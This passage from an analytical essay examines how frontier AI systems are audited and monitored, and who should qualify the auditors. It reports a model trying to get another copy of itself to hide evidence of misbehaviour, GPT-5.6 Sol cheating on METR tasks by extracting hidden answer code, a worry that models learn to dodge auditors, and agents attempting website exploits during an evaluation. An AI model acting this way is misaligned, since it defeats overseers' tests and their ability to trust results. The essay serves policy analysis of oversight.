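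Another experiment in the study is closer to what developers may do next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used only 2,400 examples to raise that version's alignment score on a Petri audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. Petri was a fresh test in the small-model experiments because the AI researchers had been working towards other benchmarks, but Sonnet 5 worked towards the Petri score itself. Some of the gain may therefore reflect what Petri fails to detect, just as a pump designer that trains on an assessor's verdicts drifts towards the code that the assessor handles worst.

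Anthropic also uses its own models to rate how far AI has taken over its research. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the ratings draw on internal records such as Slack messages. More than 90% of the work is at the "leads" level or the one below, in which AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At least 64% is therefore at the lower level, so a slightly biased rater could shift the 26% figure by several points. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

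The same announcement shows that people do little of the checking. An AI monitor examines every action of Anthropic's research agents before it takes effect. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, one or two in every thousand, for further automated review. About 50 a week go to people. The flagging rate implies 50 to 100 million records a week, so people see about one in every one to two million. AI systems select these cases by ranking them highest, so they are not a random sample.

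Unlike a pump, an AI model under assessment could also cooperate with a related model that is judging it. OpenAI disclosed incidents to METR in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Using another company's model as the judge would make such cooperation harder, but would remove only some of the blind spots the two models share.

### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

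In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, calculated from over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

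| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

An invented example shows how a scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose the model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, its success rate is 30%. The rate rises to 60% (3 of 5) if METR discards the cheating attempts and to 80% if it counts them as successes. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's horizon under the usual rule but within it under the other two.

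Each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as asked, but understates its ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success is closer to what matters for security, where the danger is that a model gets a result by any available means. If a certifier refused release to any model with a horizon above 40 hours, the same test results would let GPT-5.6 Sol pass under the usual rule and make it fail under either alternative.

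METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. Both are reasonable evidence, but the scores came from the model's developer and the trend is an extrapolation.

Scoring rules matter less when a product rarely exploits them. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected a score on a web research benchmark from 83.97% to 83.73% after a better detector found three more unintended solutions.

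METR found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and disclosed it, and hidden scheming might have come to light in the same way. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A clean audit can mean either that the model improved or that it learned what auditors look for, and auditors cannot tell which by testing only the finished model.

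### Who qualifies the auditors?

METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the text. It reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Several efforts to build firmer oversight are under way.

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary, one-page accord with President Trump. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, assessments by "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and a board committee to oversee the results, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will meet to develop standards themselves.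 Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The objection is correct, although Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications. The four commitments also don't cover the AI tools that auditors use.

**Embedded evaluators** work inside the developer with much the same access as its employees. Apollo Research, which hopes to do this work itself, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model come too late, because a model can do harm inside the company months before its release. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a team from METR, which will publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators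 in November, but Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), considers the agreements weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

Here the developer chooses its evaluators. Anthropic's criteria include expertise, including in how evaluations go wrong, and independence, which rules out holding shares in the company. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them. A security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objects that METR's six people cannot audit a whole frontier developer and that much will go unreviewed. With so many records to review, the six have an obvious reason to let an AI system, perhaps the developer's own, read them first.

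Outside scrutiny can still work on a small scale. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. Readers can check that objection without trusting METR, just as an engineer can check a reported fault in a controller.

Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits of AI developers from 2028, while California's approach is a registry of auditors. A registry can make auditors easier to identify, but a listing is evidence of competence only if someone tested the auditor first. Rules for either scheme could include the duties that accreditors already place on certifiers that use AI tools.

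The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 92 it may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission, not the company under assessment, chooses the experts, who must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI providers. The article leaves detailed arrangements to later legislation and has no rules on AI tools the experts may use.

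There should be a rule for the auditors' tools because an AI model under test, unlike a pump on a test rig, can attack and damage outside systems. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report from November 2026 about AI agents that attempted exploits on the research institute's website during another organisation's alignment evaluation.

### Private auditors or public ones?

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators. Every developer must hire a regulator, and any regulator that fails to achieve those outcomes loses its licence. Supporters expect private firms to pay enough to attract specialists and to update their methods faster than a legislature could. Desai likewise favours minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and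 independent quality reviews for private assessors.

The main objection is that the developer pays and can choose the most lenient auditor. PIP's implants passed through a licensed private certifier too. Money is short even for today's evaluators, which are mostly nonprofits. In a CNBC report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University asked who would pay them. The report also describes three dismissals at OpenAI. Two of the former employees believe the company dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, auditors who depend on insiders for information are worse off if those insiders are afraid to talk.

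Public evaluators don't need the developer's fees, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that no private firm would hold. Britain has the AI Security Institute. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Critics of the present arrangement compare it to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. Anthropic itself has used the analogy of bank examiners, who work for the government and are stationed in teams at large banks.

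But access under an agreement can end when a company or a new administration loses interest. A government may also be reluctant to find fault with an industry it is promoting. Trump has praised the executives' "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he will leave the companies alone. His new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Public bodies also compete with developers for the same specialists, but offer much lower salaries.

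The two approaches can be combined to cover the tools as well. A public body could keep a secret collection of models with planted faults, such as hidden objectives, and license only private auditors who find enough of the faults with the AI tools they use in real audits. As with proficiency tests for laboratories, it would not have to understand each tool. But the models would be hard to get, because no public evaluator trains frontier models. Developers would have to supply them, and a developer that plants the faults knows what the auditors will be looking for.
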